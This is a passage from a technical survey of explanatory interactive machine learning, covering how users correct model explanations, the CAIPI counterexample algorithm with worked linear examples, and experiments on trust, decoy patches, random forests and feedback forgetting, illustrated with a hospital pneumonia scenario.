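A person who marks the irrelevant features among five highlighted ones chooses from 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, which gives at most five bits of information. Accepting or rejecting an altered input gives at most one bit. Answers that are easy to predict give less information, and a wrong mark still does some harm. Users also can't mark a feature as irrelevant if the explainer failed to highlight it. Marking relevant parts avoids this problem but takes longer, as Zaidan and colleagues found with film reviews.

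Rules can correct many records at once, but they are hard to write well. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, note that existing methods rely on experts to write effective rules in one attempt, with little guidance. The paper describes it as an open question whether experts should spend their time writing rules or labeling instances. Starting from existing rules may help. In a preliminary study, Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning*, found that giving experts rules raised productivity and allowed fewer, less expert people to do the work.

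*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested rule editing with 43 students on three tasks: predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Each student saw a decision tree, a branching set of rules, that summarised a neural network. Fifteen could only read it, 14 could edit it, and 14 could edit it with automatic suggestions for thresholds and structure. The experimenters trained the network on one part of the data and gave the students a guideline rule derived from another part, so that the rule and the network would conflict.

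| What the students could do | Accuracy on the network's original data | Accuracy on the data behind the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edit unaided | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edit with suggestions | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Editing therefore moved the model towards the data that the guideline described and away from its original data. That is an improvement only if the guideline is right about the cases the model will be used on. The overall effect of the three conditions in the last column was not statistically significant. Students who could edit were better at predicting the model's answers before they saw the explanation for the case. On heart disease, those who edited unaided predicted 89% correctly, against 61% for those who only read. But the students who edited had written some of the rules themselves, which makes the answers easier to predict.

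In an earlier study of 14 students, Chen and colleagues found that students often had trouble choosing thresholds. One student knew that age affects income but not where to put the cutoff. A hospital could reduce this problem by showing the distribution of real values next to each threshold. The hospital could not use the editing method on an opaque model, because the method turns the rules directly into a neural network.

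### Editing the training data

A user who controls the training set can also correct it directly by dropping a column or a group of records. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 people with healthcare experience 15 minutes to improve a diabetes classifier that started at 80% accuracy. They could remove columns, exclude records outside a chosen range, or select automatic repairs for problems such as extreme values. The system retrained the model after each change. Twenty-five participants saw summaries of the training data, 27 saw SHAP scores and rules that described the model, and 18 saw both.

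Of the 18 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 16 raised the model's accuracy. The paper gives success rates of 59.25% for the group with data summaries and 40% for the group with model explanations. But 59.25% fits 16 of 27 people and 40% fits 10 of 25, so the paper may have swapped the two figures. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these two groups. Seeing both kinds led to better accuracy than seeing either one alone, but it felt like more work. Trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups.

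Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations were better than none. Participants could also try several versions and keep the one with the highest test accuracy, so some of the improvement may be luck. In separate interviews with 30 healthcare workers, 16 found explanations of the model alone insufficient or hard to act on. One objection from nursing staff was that practitioners already know a feature's medical importance, so a computed score for it does not tell them what to change.

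### Written reasons and Rhino-Cyt

Rhino-Cyt classifies cells from the lining of the nose into nine types. *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for it that lets specialists correct explanations in their own words. The specialist sees the predicted cell type and a written justification, and can change either or both. The system logs the changes and uses them to adapt the model.

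Doctors are used to editing text, and an edit can express more than a highlight. For example, a specialist might write that a cell's colour matters only if the stain is fresh. Converting this sentence into something the classifier can learn from is difficult. Esposito and colleagues list several possible training methods and say that for deep networks the system would turn feedback into additional data points, but they do not specify how to derive them from an edited sentence. A written justification may also differ from what drives the prediction, in which case correcting the text would not correct the classifier. The paper reports no user evaluation, but lists studies of usability, accuracy and mental effort as future work.

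### Effects on trust

Giving feedback can change how users see a model even if the model stays the same. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 images in three rounds, with boxes around the faces a detector had supposedly found. The experimenters had made the boxes by hand, with errors in 18 images. Some participants deleted and redrew boxes, and were told the system would learn from this between rounds. The others only said whether each output was right. Those who corrected boxes trusted the system less and gave it lower accuracy estimates, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant.

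Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting the errors made them more memorable. However, the two groups differed both in the work they did and in what they believed would happen to their answers. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested these two differences separately. In its first experiment, 107 people saw the face detector at a constant 80% accuracy. Telling people that the detector was learning made no significant difference. People who redrew boxes rated its change over time more negatively than people who didn't. The differences in trust and estimated accuracy were not significant, although the paper's abstract reports a loss of both. The experiment also reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it is not a fully independent test.

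The other two experiments come closer to explanation correction. A classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and participants saw the five words that contributed most to each answer. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the classifier's labels and rated the words, and a third also chose better words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy among either the 144 crowd workers or the 94 students.

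Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast with the face detector to subjectivity, since people can disagree about which five words are most relevant but not about where a face is. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in reading time and number of items, and no experiment varied subjectivity alone.

Participants in both text experiments thought the classifier became more accurate over the three rounds, although its accuracy never changed. This happened even among those who had no reason to think it was learning. A clinician's impression that the model has improved after a correction is therefore poor evidence that it has.

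Of the 17 students studied by Teso and Kersting, 82% wanted to test the system on ten more images when they saw no explanations, compared with 71% when they saw explanations that converged on the correct rule and 41% when they saw explanations that never did. The group is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the drop to 41% suggests that people who see bad explanations may give up on a model they could have corrected.

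### Noisy, incomplete and conflicting corrections

Testing the explanation first, as described earlier, filters out corrections of faults that are in the explanation but not in the model. It can't show whether the clinician is right about the medicine.

Having several people judge the same feature helps with careless errors. If three people are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But three clinicians who learned the same outdated rule will make the same mistake, so their errors are not independent. The hospital can also include a few cases with known answers to check how reliable the reviewers are. Honeycutt and colleagues excluded 10 of 104 students for failing a basic check on recognising right and wrong outputs, so even a simple task can produce some unreliable answers.

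Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight in training when the corrections behind them remain doubtful. A vendor may not accept weights, but the hospital can get a similar effect by varying how many counterexamples it adds. For example, it could add five when all three clinicians agree and one when only two do.

When corrections are incomplete, a feature the clinician left unmarked may be relevant, or the clinician may have missed it, so the hospital should record it as unknown. After retraining, the hospital can explain the same cases again and ask about any suspicious features that remain. This also catches substitutions, such as when the model replaces the ward code with the admitting doctor's name, which carries much the same information.

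Clinicians sometimes disagree because the question is too broad. One may call the ward code irrelevant while another points out that patients in intensive care are sicker. Both could be right if the code matters only in intensive care. The hospital can show them two records that differ only in the ward and ask whether the answer should change. It can first compare two general wards, then a general ward with intensive care. If the clinicians still disagree, leaving the correction out is safer until someone finds outcome data that settle the matter. If two rules give different answers for the same record, the hospital needs a separate procedure for deciding which applies.

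### Simulated users

Most papers on correction methods use a program instead of a person to give corrections. A program can answer thousands of questions at no cost and give the same answers to every method, so any difference in the results comes from the methods. It also has the right answers, usually because the experimenters planted the spurious feature. Teso and Kersting assumed for simplicity that all corrections were correct and complete, and acknowledged that real ones may be neither, especially from non-experts.

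In experiments on text, even the standard for which words are relevant can be artificial. Teso and Kersting simulated corrections for online posts about atheism and Christianity by using a statistical procedure to select about a fifth of the words as relevant. The simulated annotator objected to any other word in an explanation. Real readers might disagree with many of the procedure's choices, so an improvement on this test shows that the model can follow consistent corrections, which is easier than following a person's.

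Popordanoska and colleagues made their simulated user less than perfect. If b_i is the amount by which the F1 score of rule i falls short of 1, the program picked that rule for correction with probability

$$
P(i)=\frac{e^{\theta b_i}}{\sum_k e^{\theta b_k}} .
$$

A larger θ represents a more attentive user. Suppose three rules fall short by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With θ = 100 the user almost always picks the worst rule. With θ = 10 the user picks it 87% of the time, and with θ = 1 40% of the time, which is close to a random choice.

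Lowering the simulated user's attention (θ) did little harm on the three datasets where this was reported, and it improved the results on one of them. But θ affects only which rule the user examines. The simulated user always finds a mistake if the rule it chose covers one, and it never takes a correct prediction for an error. Before involving clinicians, a hospital could use a harsher simulation to test how much bad feedback its model can tolerate. It could reverse 10% and then 20% of the corrections at random and, in a separate run, make the same wrong correction on every record with a given feature. The repeated error is likely to do more damage because the wrong examples all push the model in the same direction.

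## Turning a corrected explanation into training examples

When a clinician marks the ward code as irrelevant, the vendor can't train on the mark itself. Teso and Kersting's algorithm, CAIPI, converts the mark into counterexamples that the vendor can train on without changing its training method.

### The CAIPI algorithm

CAIPI starts with a set L of labelled examples, a pool U of unlabelled inputs and a limit T on the number of rounds. The algorithm has 13 lines:

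1. f ← Fit(L). Train a model f on the labelled examples.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 11.
3. x ← SelectQuery(f, U). Choose an input from the pool, usually one with an uncertain prediction.
4. ŷ ← f(x). Get the model's prediction.
5. ẑ ← Explain(f, x, ŷ). Run the explainer on that prediction.
6. Show the user x, ŷ and ẑ.
7. Obtain the correct label y and a correction C, the set of components that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.
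8. Call ToCounterExamples(C), which makes the counterexamples.
9. Add (x, y) and the counterexamples to L.
10. Remove x from U, along with any input that matches a counterexample.
11. f ← Fit(L). Train again on the enlarged set.
12. Stop after T rounds, or earlier if the model is good enough.
13. Return f.

Lines 1 and 11 need retraining access. Line 4 needs query access, as does line 5 if the explainer is model-agnostic, like LIME. If the vendor hides its training set, the hospital sends the vendor the new examples, and the vendor carries out line 9. Retraining after every case could be slow and expensive, so a hospital might collect corrections for 20 cases and retrain once.

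At line 7, the user has nothing to correct if the model is right for the right reasons. If it is right for the wrong reasons, the user marks the components that should not matter, and these form C. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies only the correct label. Teso and Kersting assume the explanation must then be wrong too, but don't ask the user to correct it.

The rule for wrong predictions discards some information. If the ward code caused the mistake, the relabelled record enters the training set with its ward code unchanged, and nothing in it shows that the code was the cause. The hospital could make copies of this record too, using the corrected label. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in this broader form, correcting the copies' labels where needed.

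### Making the copies

For each component in C, CAIPI makes c copies of the input, where the user chooses c to suit the task. A copy differs from the original only in that component, and its label is the model's prediction, which is correct in this case. If the clinician marks the ward code and the day of admission, and c is 5, the hospital gets 10 copies. Two of them might look like this:

| Record | Age | Low blood pressure | Ward code | Day | Label |
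|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | yes | B4 | Monday | high risk |
| Copy with a new ward | 71 | yes | A2 | Monday | high risk |
| Copy with a new day | 71 | yes | B4 | Friday | high risk |

Teso and Kersting allow three kinds of replacement value: a random one, a chosen alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class. Values from the same class come from real records, but they are useless if every record in the class has the same value, because the copy then duplicates the original. If nearly all high-risk patients in the data came from ward B4, the hospital should draw replacement codes from the records of all patients.

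This method relies on the clinician's judgment that the ward doesn't matter. If it does matter, every copy with a different ward may have the wrong label, and a larger c adds more of these copies to the training data.

### The max-margin argument

Teso and Kersting justify the method for a linear support vector machine, which computes the score ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b. Here φ(x) is the list of features, w holds their weights and b is a constant. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training finds the smallest weights for which every example satisfies

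$$
y\,\bigl(\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle+b\bigr)\ge 1 ,
$$

where the label y is +1 or −1. An example lies on the margin if the two sides are equal.

Suppose there are two features and only the first is relevant. The second should then have a weight of zero, which means that w should be orthogonal to (0, 1), the direction in which the irrelevant feature varies. Each counterexample adds one more constraint of the form above. If two copies x̄ and x̄′ of the same input both lie on the margin, their scores are equal, and subtracting one from the other gives

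$$
\langle w,\ \phi(\bar x)-\phi(\bar x')\rangle=0 .
$$

The copies differ only in the second feature, so the difference between them is (0, t) for some nonzero t. The equation becomes w₂t = 0, so w₂ must be zero. The original input can replace one of the copies, since it satisfies the same kind of constraint.

For example, suppose the true feature x₁ equals the label and a decoy x₂ equals twice the label. The data then consist of (1, 2) with label +1 and (−1, −2) with label −1. Both points give the constraint w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet it are (0.2, 0.4). Adding copies with the same labels but the decoy reversed, (1, −2) and (−1, 2), adds the constraint w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that meet both constraints are (1, 0), which put all four points on the margin and give the decoy no weight.

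The result depends on how much the decoy changes in the copies. If it changes only from 2 to 1 and from −2 to −1, the smallest weights are (0.5, 0.5). The original points no longer lie on the margin, so the subtraction doesn't apply, and the model still misclassifies (1, −2), with a score of −0.5. Replacement values should therefore cover the feature's full possible range.

Teso and Kersting say only that counterexamples encourage orthogonality. The proof does not carry over exactly to classes that overlap or to a neural network, which has no single weight for each input feature. The argument also implies that copies away from the margin have no effect. In the longer 2018 version of the paper, Teso and Kersting therefore suggest making only the copies that would influence the current model, but leave this for future work.

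### A worked example with ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large weights, and its solution is easy to calculate by hand. With the same two features and a penalty of 0.1, it minimises

$$
\text{mean of }(y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2)^2+0.1\,(w_1^2+w_2^2) .
$$

In the original data, the mean of x₁² is 1, the mean of x₂² is 4 and the mean of x₁x₂ is 2. The mean of x₁y is 1 and the mean of x₂y is 2. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

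$$
1.1\,w_1+2\,w_2=1,\qquad 2\,w_1+4.1\,w_2=2 ,
$$

so w₁ = 0.1/0.51 ≈ 0.20 and w₂ = 0.2/0.51 ≈ 0.39. The decoy gets the larger weight because its values are larger, so it can contribute the same amount to the score at a lower penalty.

The model predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. When the decoy agrees with a label of +1, the score is 0.20 + 0.78 = 0.98. When it disagrees, the score is 0.20 − 0.78, which is −0.59 when calculated from the unrounded values, so the prediction is wrong. On test data with a random decoy, the model would be wrong half the time.

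Now suppose that the user adds one copy of each example with the decoy set at random to 2 or −2. For 100 examples, about 50 copies will have a decoy that agrees with the label and 50 one that disagrees. Over all 200 examples, the mean of x₂² is still 4, but the means of x₁x₂ and x₂y fall from 2 to 1. The equations become

$$
1.1\,w_1+w_2=1,\qquad w_1+4.1\,w_2=1 ,
$$

and the weights are 3.1/3.51 ≈ 0.88 and 0.1/3.51 ≈ 0.03. With a decoy that disagrees, the score is now 0.83, so the errors disappear. Further copies change little:

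| Random copies per example | Weight of true feature | Weight of decoy | Score for label +1 when the decoy disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

Many decoys are harder to remove than one, at least when the altered copies only add noise to them. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, treat altered copies as robustness training, which teaches a model to keep its output steady when the input changes. One of their methods adds random noise to the irrelevant features without replacing their values. They analyse a linear model in which D irrelevant features (the decoys) all equal the label, while the one relevant feature equals the label plus noise. If the noise in the relevant feature has a variance of 1/10, that feature's weight is 10/(10 +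 D), which falls from 0.91 with one decoy to 0.50 with ten and 0.09 with 100.

This happens because the noise added to separate decoys averages out, so 100 noisy decoys together still reveal the label. A user can avoid the problem in the copies by replacing all the decoys at once with values unrelated to the label. But the original examples remain in the training set with their decoys intact.

### Decoy patches on Fashion-MNIST

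The clothing pictures on which Teso and Kersting compared counterexamples with the gradient penalty came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images in ten classes. As in the digit experiment of Ross and colleagues, a grey patch gave away the class in the training images but not in the test images. The full results include training accuracy:

| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
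|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 copy per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 copies per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 copies per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

The first copy raised test accuracy by 34 points and the next four by less than four points, the same pattern as in the ridge example. Training accuracy fell, as expected once the patch was no longer a reliable clue. The half-point difference between five copies and the gradient penalty is too small to show which is better, since Teso and Kersting give no margin of error. The experiment tests only the part of CAIPI that makes copies and retrains, since nobody read any explanations.

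Friedrich and colleagues repeated the test with a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and averaged five runs. Without correction it scored 58.3%. Counterexamples raised this to 87.7% and the gradient penalty to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% for the same network on pictures without patches. On digits, counterexamples raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.9%, as high as training without patches. Counterexamples also worked when Friedrich and colleagues added them only after the network had trained on the patches for 50 passes through the data. This suggests they could help a customer whose vendor updates an existing model instead of training a new one.

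Counterexamples did much worse when the corrections were incomplete. When the simulated user marked only the top half of each patch, test accuracy on the clothing pictures rose by 3.4 points, compared with 29.4 for complete marks. Friedrich and colleagues explain that the copies still contained half of each patch, which was enough to reveal the class. With the same half-marked patches, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 24.2 points. Marking an area that contained neither the patch nor the clothing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

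The same problem can arise in hospital records. CAIPI as published changes one marked component at a time, so a copy with a new ward code keeps the admitting doctor's name, which can still reveal the original ward. The hospital should change both in the same copy.

Counterexamples also required the most feedback of the six methods that Friedrich and colleagues compared, considerably more than the gradient penalty, which needed corrections for only a few dozen images. A program can make the copies with little effort, but a person must first mark each image unless the spurious feature is easy to locate automatically.

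Counterexamples have one theoretical advantage over the gradient penalty. The penalty makes the output insensitive to tiny changes around each training example, but Heo and colleagues show that a network can meet this requirement at every training point and still change its output when the irrelevant feature changes by more. A counterexample can make that larger change by giving the feature a different value. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining robustness training with the gradient penalty, which requires control of the training procedure.

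### Photographs without planted patches

Results are weaker when the spurious feature occurs naturally. Friedrich and colleagues tried all six methods on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches sometimes appear beside the lesion and correlate with the diagnosis. They tested on images without patches. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.5% with counterexamples, and none of the other methods improved it.

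The explanations barely changed either. With counterexamples, the share of the coloured patch that LIME highlighted fell from 63.6% to 61.5%, whereas the equivalent share on the clothing pictures fell from 57.6% to 31.1%. Friedrich and colleagues also found signs of other spurious features in the skin images, such as dark corners, so correcting one feature may not help if the network can use another.

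Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, tested CAIPI on 1,830 photographs, each showing one person labelled male or female. They treated everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant and altered it in the copies, for example by inverting or shifting its colours. In each round they corrected five images that the model had either been unsure about or classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how well the highlighted area overlapped the person, on a scale from 0 to 1.

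| Images corrected | Copies per image | Accuracy | Overlap with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.6% | 0.32 |
| Uncertain | 1 | 75.4% | 0.34 |
| Uncertain | 3 | 72.0% | 0.39 |
| Uncertain | 5 | 71.2% | 0.23 |
| Confident | 1 | 72.9% | 0.38 |
| Confident | 3 | 64.4% | 0.42 |
| Confident | 5 | 66.1% | 0.50 |

The only gain in accuracy was about two images in a test set of 257. Satriani and colleagues write that the focus on the person improved as the number of copies increased, but their figures support this only for the confident images. With five copies of each uncertain image, the overlap was worse than with no correction.

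The largest improvement in overlap came with a loss of more than eight points of accuracy. One possible reason is that the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. If backgrounds were correlated with gender in both, a network that stopped using them would lose information that was still useful on the test set. The oddly coloured backgrounds may also have made the copies less useful. The experiment can't separate these explanations without photographs in which background and gender are unrelated. It also used the exact outlines of the people as simulated feedback, which real users would rarely provide.

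### The colors task and newsgroup posts

In the "colors" task, the matching-corners rule and the top-row rule fit the labels equally well, so any shift between them must come from the corrections.

Teso and Kersting gave the classifier one feature for each pair of pixels, recording whether the two had the same colour. With 25 pixels, that makes 300 features. They picked one rule as the right one, and a simulated user marked any highlighted pixel that the rule didn't need. The counterexamples recoloured the marked pixels in every other way that was consistent with the label. To see which rule the classifier was using, Teso and Kersting split its learned weights into three parts:

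$$
w=\alpha_0 w_0^*+\alpha_1 w_1^*+\text{residual} .
$$

Here w₀* and w₁* are the ideal weights for the corner rule and the top-row rule, so α₀ and α₁ measure how much the classifier uses each rule.

The L1 support vector machine, which keeps the sum of the absolute weights small and so pushes most of them to zero, followed the corrections. It moved clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections supported it, and learned the top-row rule, which it already favoured, faster when they supported that rule instead. The standard L2 version, which keeps the sum of the squared weights small, hardly responded. It tends to spread weight over all the features that carry the same information.

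An L2 penalty does not always prevent correction, since the ridge regression in the worked example had one and was still corrected. A likely difference is that one copy in the worked example could change the entire decoy. The corner rule is spread over six pairs of pixels, and recolouring one corner changes only three of them. A classifier that uses both rules can still label such a copy correctly from the other three pairs and the top row, so training on the copy does little to reduce its use of the corner rule.

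Teso and Kersting used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, for the posts about atheism and Christianity from the 20 newsgroups collection. They chose the posts by uncertainty sampling. Instead of making randomised copies, they adapted Zaidan and colleagues' contrast examples to the words that the simulated user had marked as irrelevant.

With corrections, the explanations identified the relevant words more accurately throughout training, both for the posts shown to the user and for the test posts. This suggests that the effect of corrections can extend to posts the user never saw. Teso and Kersting claim that the explanations improved, but not that the labels became more accurate.

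### Whether a hidden model can follow a correction

A user who can't see inside a model can't know in advance whether it will respond to counterexamples as the L1 support vector machine does or as the L2 version does.

Even a model that can follow a correction may need far more copies than the user expects, because of a setting the user can't see. Suppose a vendor has 50,000 examples like those in the ridge example, and the hospital can only add copies with a random decoy. With a penalty of 0.1, adding 500 copies gives weights of about 0.30 for the true feature and 0.34 for the decoy, so the model is still wrong whenever the decoy disagrees. The number of copies needed to stop the errors depends on the penalty:

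| Penalty | Copies needed | Share of the original data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 190 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | About 1,900 | 3.8% |
| 1 | About 19,000 | 38% |

Before the correction, any given input gets the same label from all three models, because the decoy's weight in each is exactly twice the true feature's. The hospital therefore couldn't identify its model from label queries, however many it made. A real model has many more hidden settings than these three, and the hospital can't calculate the required number of copies for it.

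*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) examines how well small networks learn to ignore a change in the input when trained on altered copies of digits. Its experiments suggest that this is harder for models with more parameters and takes more data for nonlinear models.

Architecture can also determine whether added data work better than a change to the training error. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compares the two approaches on ten networks that recognise objects from sets of points in three dimensions. One approach adds rotated, noisy or partly hidden versions of the objects to the training data, and the other also adds a term to the training error that rewards consistent outputs across these versions. On distorted test objects, added data alone worked better for a network called PointNet++, but the extra term raised the accuracy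 of another, RISurConv, from 0.529 to 0.609. These networks were learning to ignore distortions rather than features marked by a user, but a customer who can only supply data also doesn't know whether changing the training error would work better.

A vendor willing to change its training procedure may be able to get more from the same examples. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses pairs of inputs that have the same content and differ only in a spurious feature, much like an original and its counterexample. During training, it applies an additional correction when the network's outputs for the two inputs differ. The method is designed for cases where such pairs are available for only a small part of the training data, for example 3%.

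Without the vendor's help, the hospital has to find out how the model responds by trying. It could add copies for a few hundred records, have the model retrained, and submit pairs of new records that differ only in the ward code. If the outputs within each pair move closer together, it can add more copies and repeat the test. If they don't, the batch may have been too small, and the hospital should try one several times larger before concluding that the model can't learn the correction.

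## When added examples fail to help, and how to generate better ones

Adding a batch of counterexamples can change a model's outputs without improving its predictions. Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, examines how this happens in random forests, which are collections of decision trees that predict by majority vote. The argument applies only to random forests that sort tabular data into two classes, but it also led Slany to a filter that works with any model.

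### How copies change a random forest

A decision tree splits records by one feature at a time, choosing the feature that leaves the purest groups. If a share p of a group has one label and the rest have the other, the group's Gini index is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². This is 0 when every record has the same label and 0.5 for an even mix. The tree uses the split with the lowest average index across the resulting groups, weighted by group size.

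Suppose 100 records divide evenly between two labels. The true feature matches the label in 80 of them and a decoy matches it in 90. Splitting on the true feature gives an index of 0.32 and splitting on the decoy gives 0.18, which is lower, so the tree uses the decoy. Now the user adds one copy of each record with the decoy set at random. The true feature still matches 80% of the labels, so its index stays at 0.32. The decoy now matches only about 70%, which raises its index to about 0.42, and the tree switches to the true feature.

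The switch is abrupt. The decoy would still match more labels than the true feature with copies of 33 typical records, but fewer with copies of 34. A user who tried 30 copies would notice no change. The change is more gradual in a forest, because the trees use different features and don't all switch at the same point.

Slany's general argument has three steps:

1. A tree is more likely to split on a relevant feature than on an irrelevant one.
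2. Adding counterexamples never lowers that probability. Slany checks two extreme cases. Copies make a split purer if the labels in its groups are randomly mixed, and they don't disturb a split that already separates the labels perfectly.
3. A better choice of features does not guarantee better predictions. The error of a random forest has a known upper bound,

$$
\frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2},
$$

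where ρ̄ is the average correlation between the trees and s, their strength, measures how reliably a single tree is right. Correlation matters because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the trees share. Slany argues that counterexamples don't reduce ρ̄, since they repeat the same relevant values, and that they raise s only if the record they came from resembles the rest of the data. Copies of an outlier may therefore leave the bound where it was or raise it. For example, if ρ̄ rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while s rises from 0.60 to 0.62, the bound rises from 0.71 to 0.80, even though the individual trees have improved.

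The proof shows only that the bound sometimes fails to fall, not how often, and a higher bound does not always mean a higher error. Its first step also assumes that irrelevant features are uncorrelated with the label, which is false for any spurious feature. In the example above, the tree preferred the decoy until the user added copies. Slany acknowledges this problem and leaves open whether the proof needs the assumption.

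A successful correction can also lower accuracy for a simpler reason. In the example, if the decoy still matches 90% of the labels in new records, a tree that switches to the true feature drops from 90% accuracy to 80%.

### Filtering out outliers

Slany's filter makes no counterexamples for outliers. It calculates the median distance from the corrected record to all other records. If the median is above a threshold δ, the user adds the record without copies, and otherwise adds five copies. The filter needs only the records, so a user can apply it without access to the model.

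Slany tested the filter on four public datasets about credit, income, diabetes and heart disease. He replaced the real labels with the output of a formula plus random noise, so he knew which features mattered. He first trained a forest of 100 trees on ten random records, then put it through 100 rounds of correction.

Slany generated the copies differently from CAIPI. He first sorted all the records into ten clusters of similar records. For each correction, he drew real records from the same cluster, kept their values for the relevant features and randomised the others. The new records therefore varied in their relevant features too, and he used the formula to label each one separately.

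The table gives the share of negative cases that the forest wrongly called positive, followed by the share of positive cases that it missed.

| Data | No copies | Five copies | Five copies with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 7.2% / 4.1% | 8.4% / 4.6% | 6.7% / 4.3% |
| Income | 2.0% / 35.8% | 1.3% / 32.1% | 2.0% / 35.8% |
| Diabetes | 7.8% / 30.4% | 5.8% / 26.9% | 4.4% / 31.4% |
| Heart disease | 17.2% / 11.4% | 17.2% / 7.8% | 14.9% / 6.8% |

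Slany also measured how often the explanations were correct, separately for positive and negative predictions, which makes 16 comparisons. The filter did better than five unfiltered copies in ten of them, worse in five, and the same in one. The counts were the same when five unfiltered copies were compared with no copies, so copies usually helped a little even without the filter. On the income data, error rates with the filter were equal to those without copies, which suggests that the filter rejected nearly every copied record.

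These figures probably overstate the filter's benefit. Slany chose δ from ten candidates separately for each dataset, and reported the best round of each run instead of the last. Most of the differences are also smaller than the variation between the five runs.

The filter would have two further problems in a hospital. It treats category codes as numbers, so it counts ward 1 as closer to ward 2 than to ward 12. It may also reject patients with rare combinations of conditions, who could be the ones the model gets wrong. Comparing each patient only with others in the same group, such as patients with asthma, might avoid this, but Slany did not test it.

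### Catastrophic feedback forgetting

A user's corrections can also fail because there are too few of them to carry much weight in the training data, so they don't affect later predictions. Slany calls this catastrophic feedback forgetting. Slany points out that an unlimited number of counterexamples would cause the opposite problem, ordinary catastrophic forgetting, where new examples overwhelm what the model learned before.

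Suppose the hospital's vendor has 10,000 pneumonia records, including 500 from patients with asthma. Only 50 of those 500 are labeled "high risk" because the others received good early care. The clinicians find ten more patients with asthma who received ordinary care and were at high risk, and the hospital adds their records.

| Training data | Patients with asthma | Labelled high risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
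| Original records | 500 | 50 | 10.0% |
| Ten corrected records added | 510 | 60 | 11.8% |
| Ten corrected records and five copies of each | 560 | 110 | 19.6% |
| Ten corrected records, then 10,000 more records like the originals | 1,010 | 110 | 10.9% |

A model that estimates risk from these shares would predict low risk for patients with asthma in every row. The hospital would need more than 400 corrected records to change the label. It could include each of the ten records 41 times, but this would also repeat anything else the ten patients happen to have in common, such as their age or ward. The last row shows that a correction can fade as the vendor adds more ordinary records.

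Slany's remedy is a hybrid called HYXIML, which keeps the user's feedback as logical rules, each with a probability, and combines their conclusions with the learned model's predictions. If a rule gives part-time workers a 0.9 probability of being a high credit risk, and the data give a 0.9 probability that Marie works part-time, the rule gives her a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probability of being a high risk.

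A program learns the rules from examples. It starts with a rule that covers everyone and adds conditions as long as they are statistically significant and improve the rule. It keeps a rule only if it makes the whole set more accurate.

Slany reports that the hybrid counteracts feedback forgetting more effectively than CAIPI. This is plausible because a separate rule doesn't lose influence when the vendor adds more records. However, rules learned from a few corrections can assign probabilities that are too extreme. In Slany's example, Marie has a high body mass index and a high health risk, Viktor has neither, and the resulting rule predicts, with probability 1, that everyone with a high index has a high risk.

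### Generating plausible images

Counterexamples can also fail because they look unlike any input the model will receive in use. Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022) tried simple image transformations in *CAIPI in Practice*. The user marked the part of an image that should matter, and a program cut it out, resized it, rotated it and moved it within the frame.

They tested this on two tasks, telling chest scans from abdomen scans and telling pullovers from T-shirts. A small network started with 100 labelled images and received another 100, one per round. The table shows the highest accuracy it reached in any round.

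| Images | Explanations corrected | No copies | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | When the prediction was right | 96.0% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Scans | Also when it was wrong | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Clothing | When the prediction was right | 95.6% | 94.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Clothing | Also when it was wrong | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 94.1% |

Adding copies made no consistent difference, and neither did correcting the explanations of wrong predictions, which CAIPI normally leaves uncorrected. The explanations didn't clearly improve either. On the scans, the average overlap between what LIME highlighted and what people had marked was 42% without copies and 43% with five.

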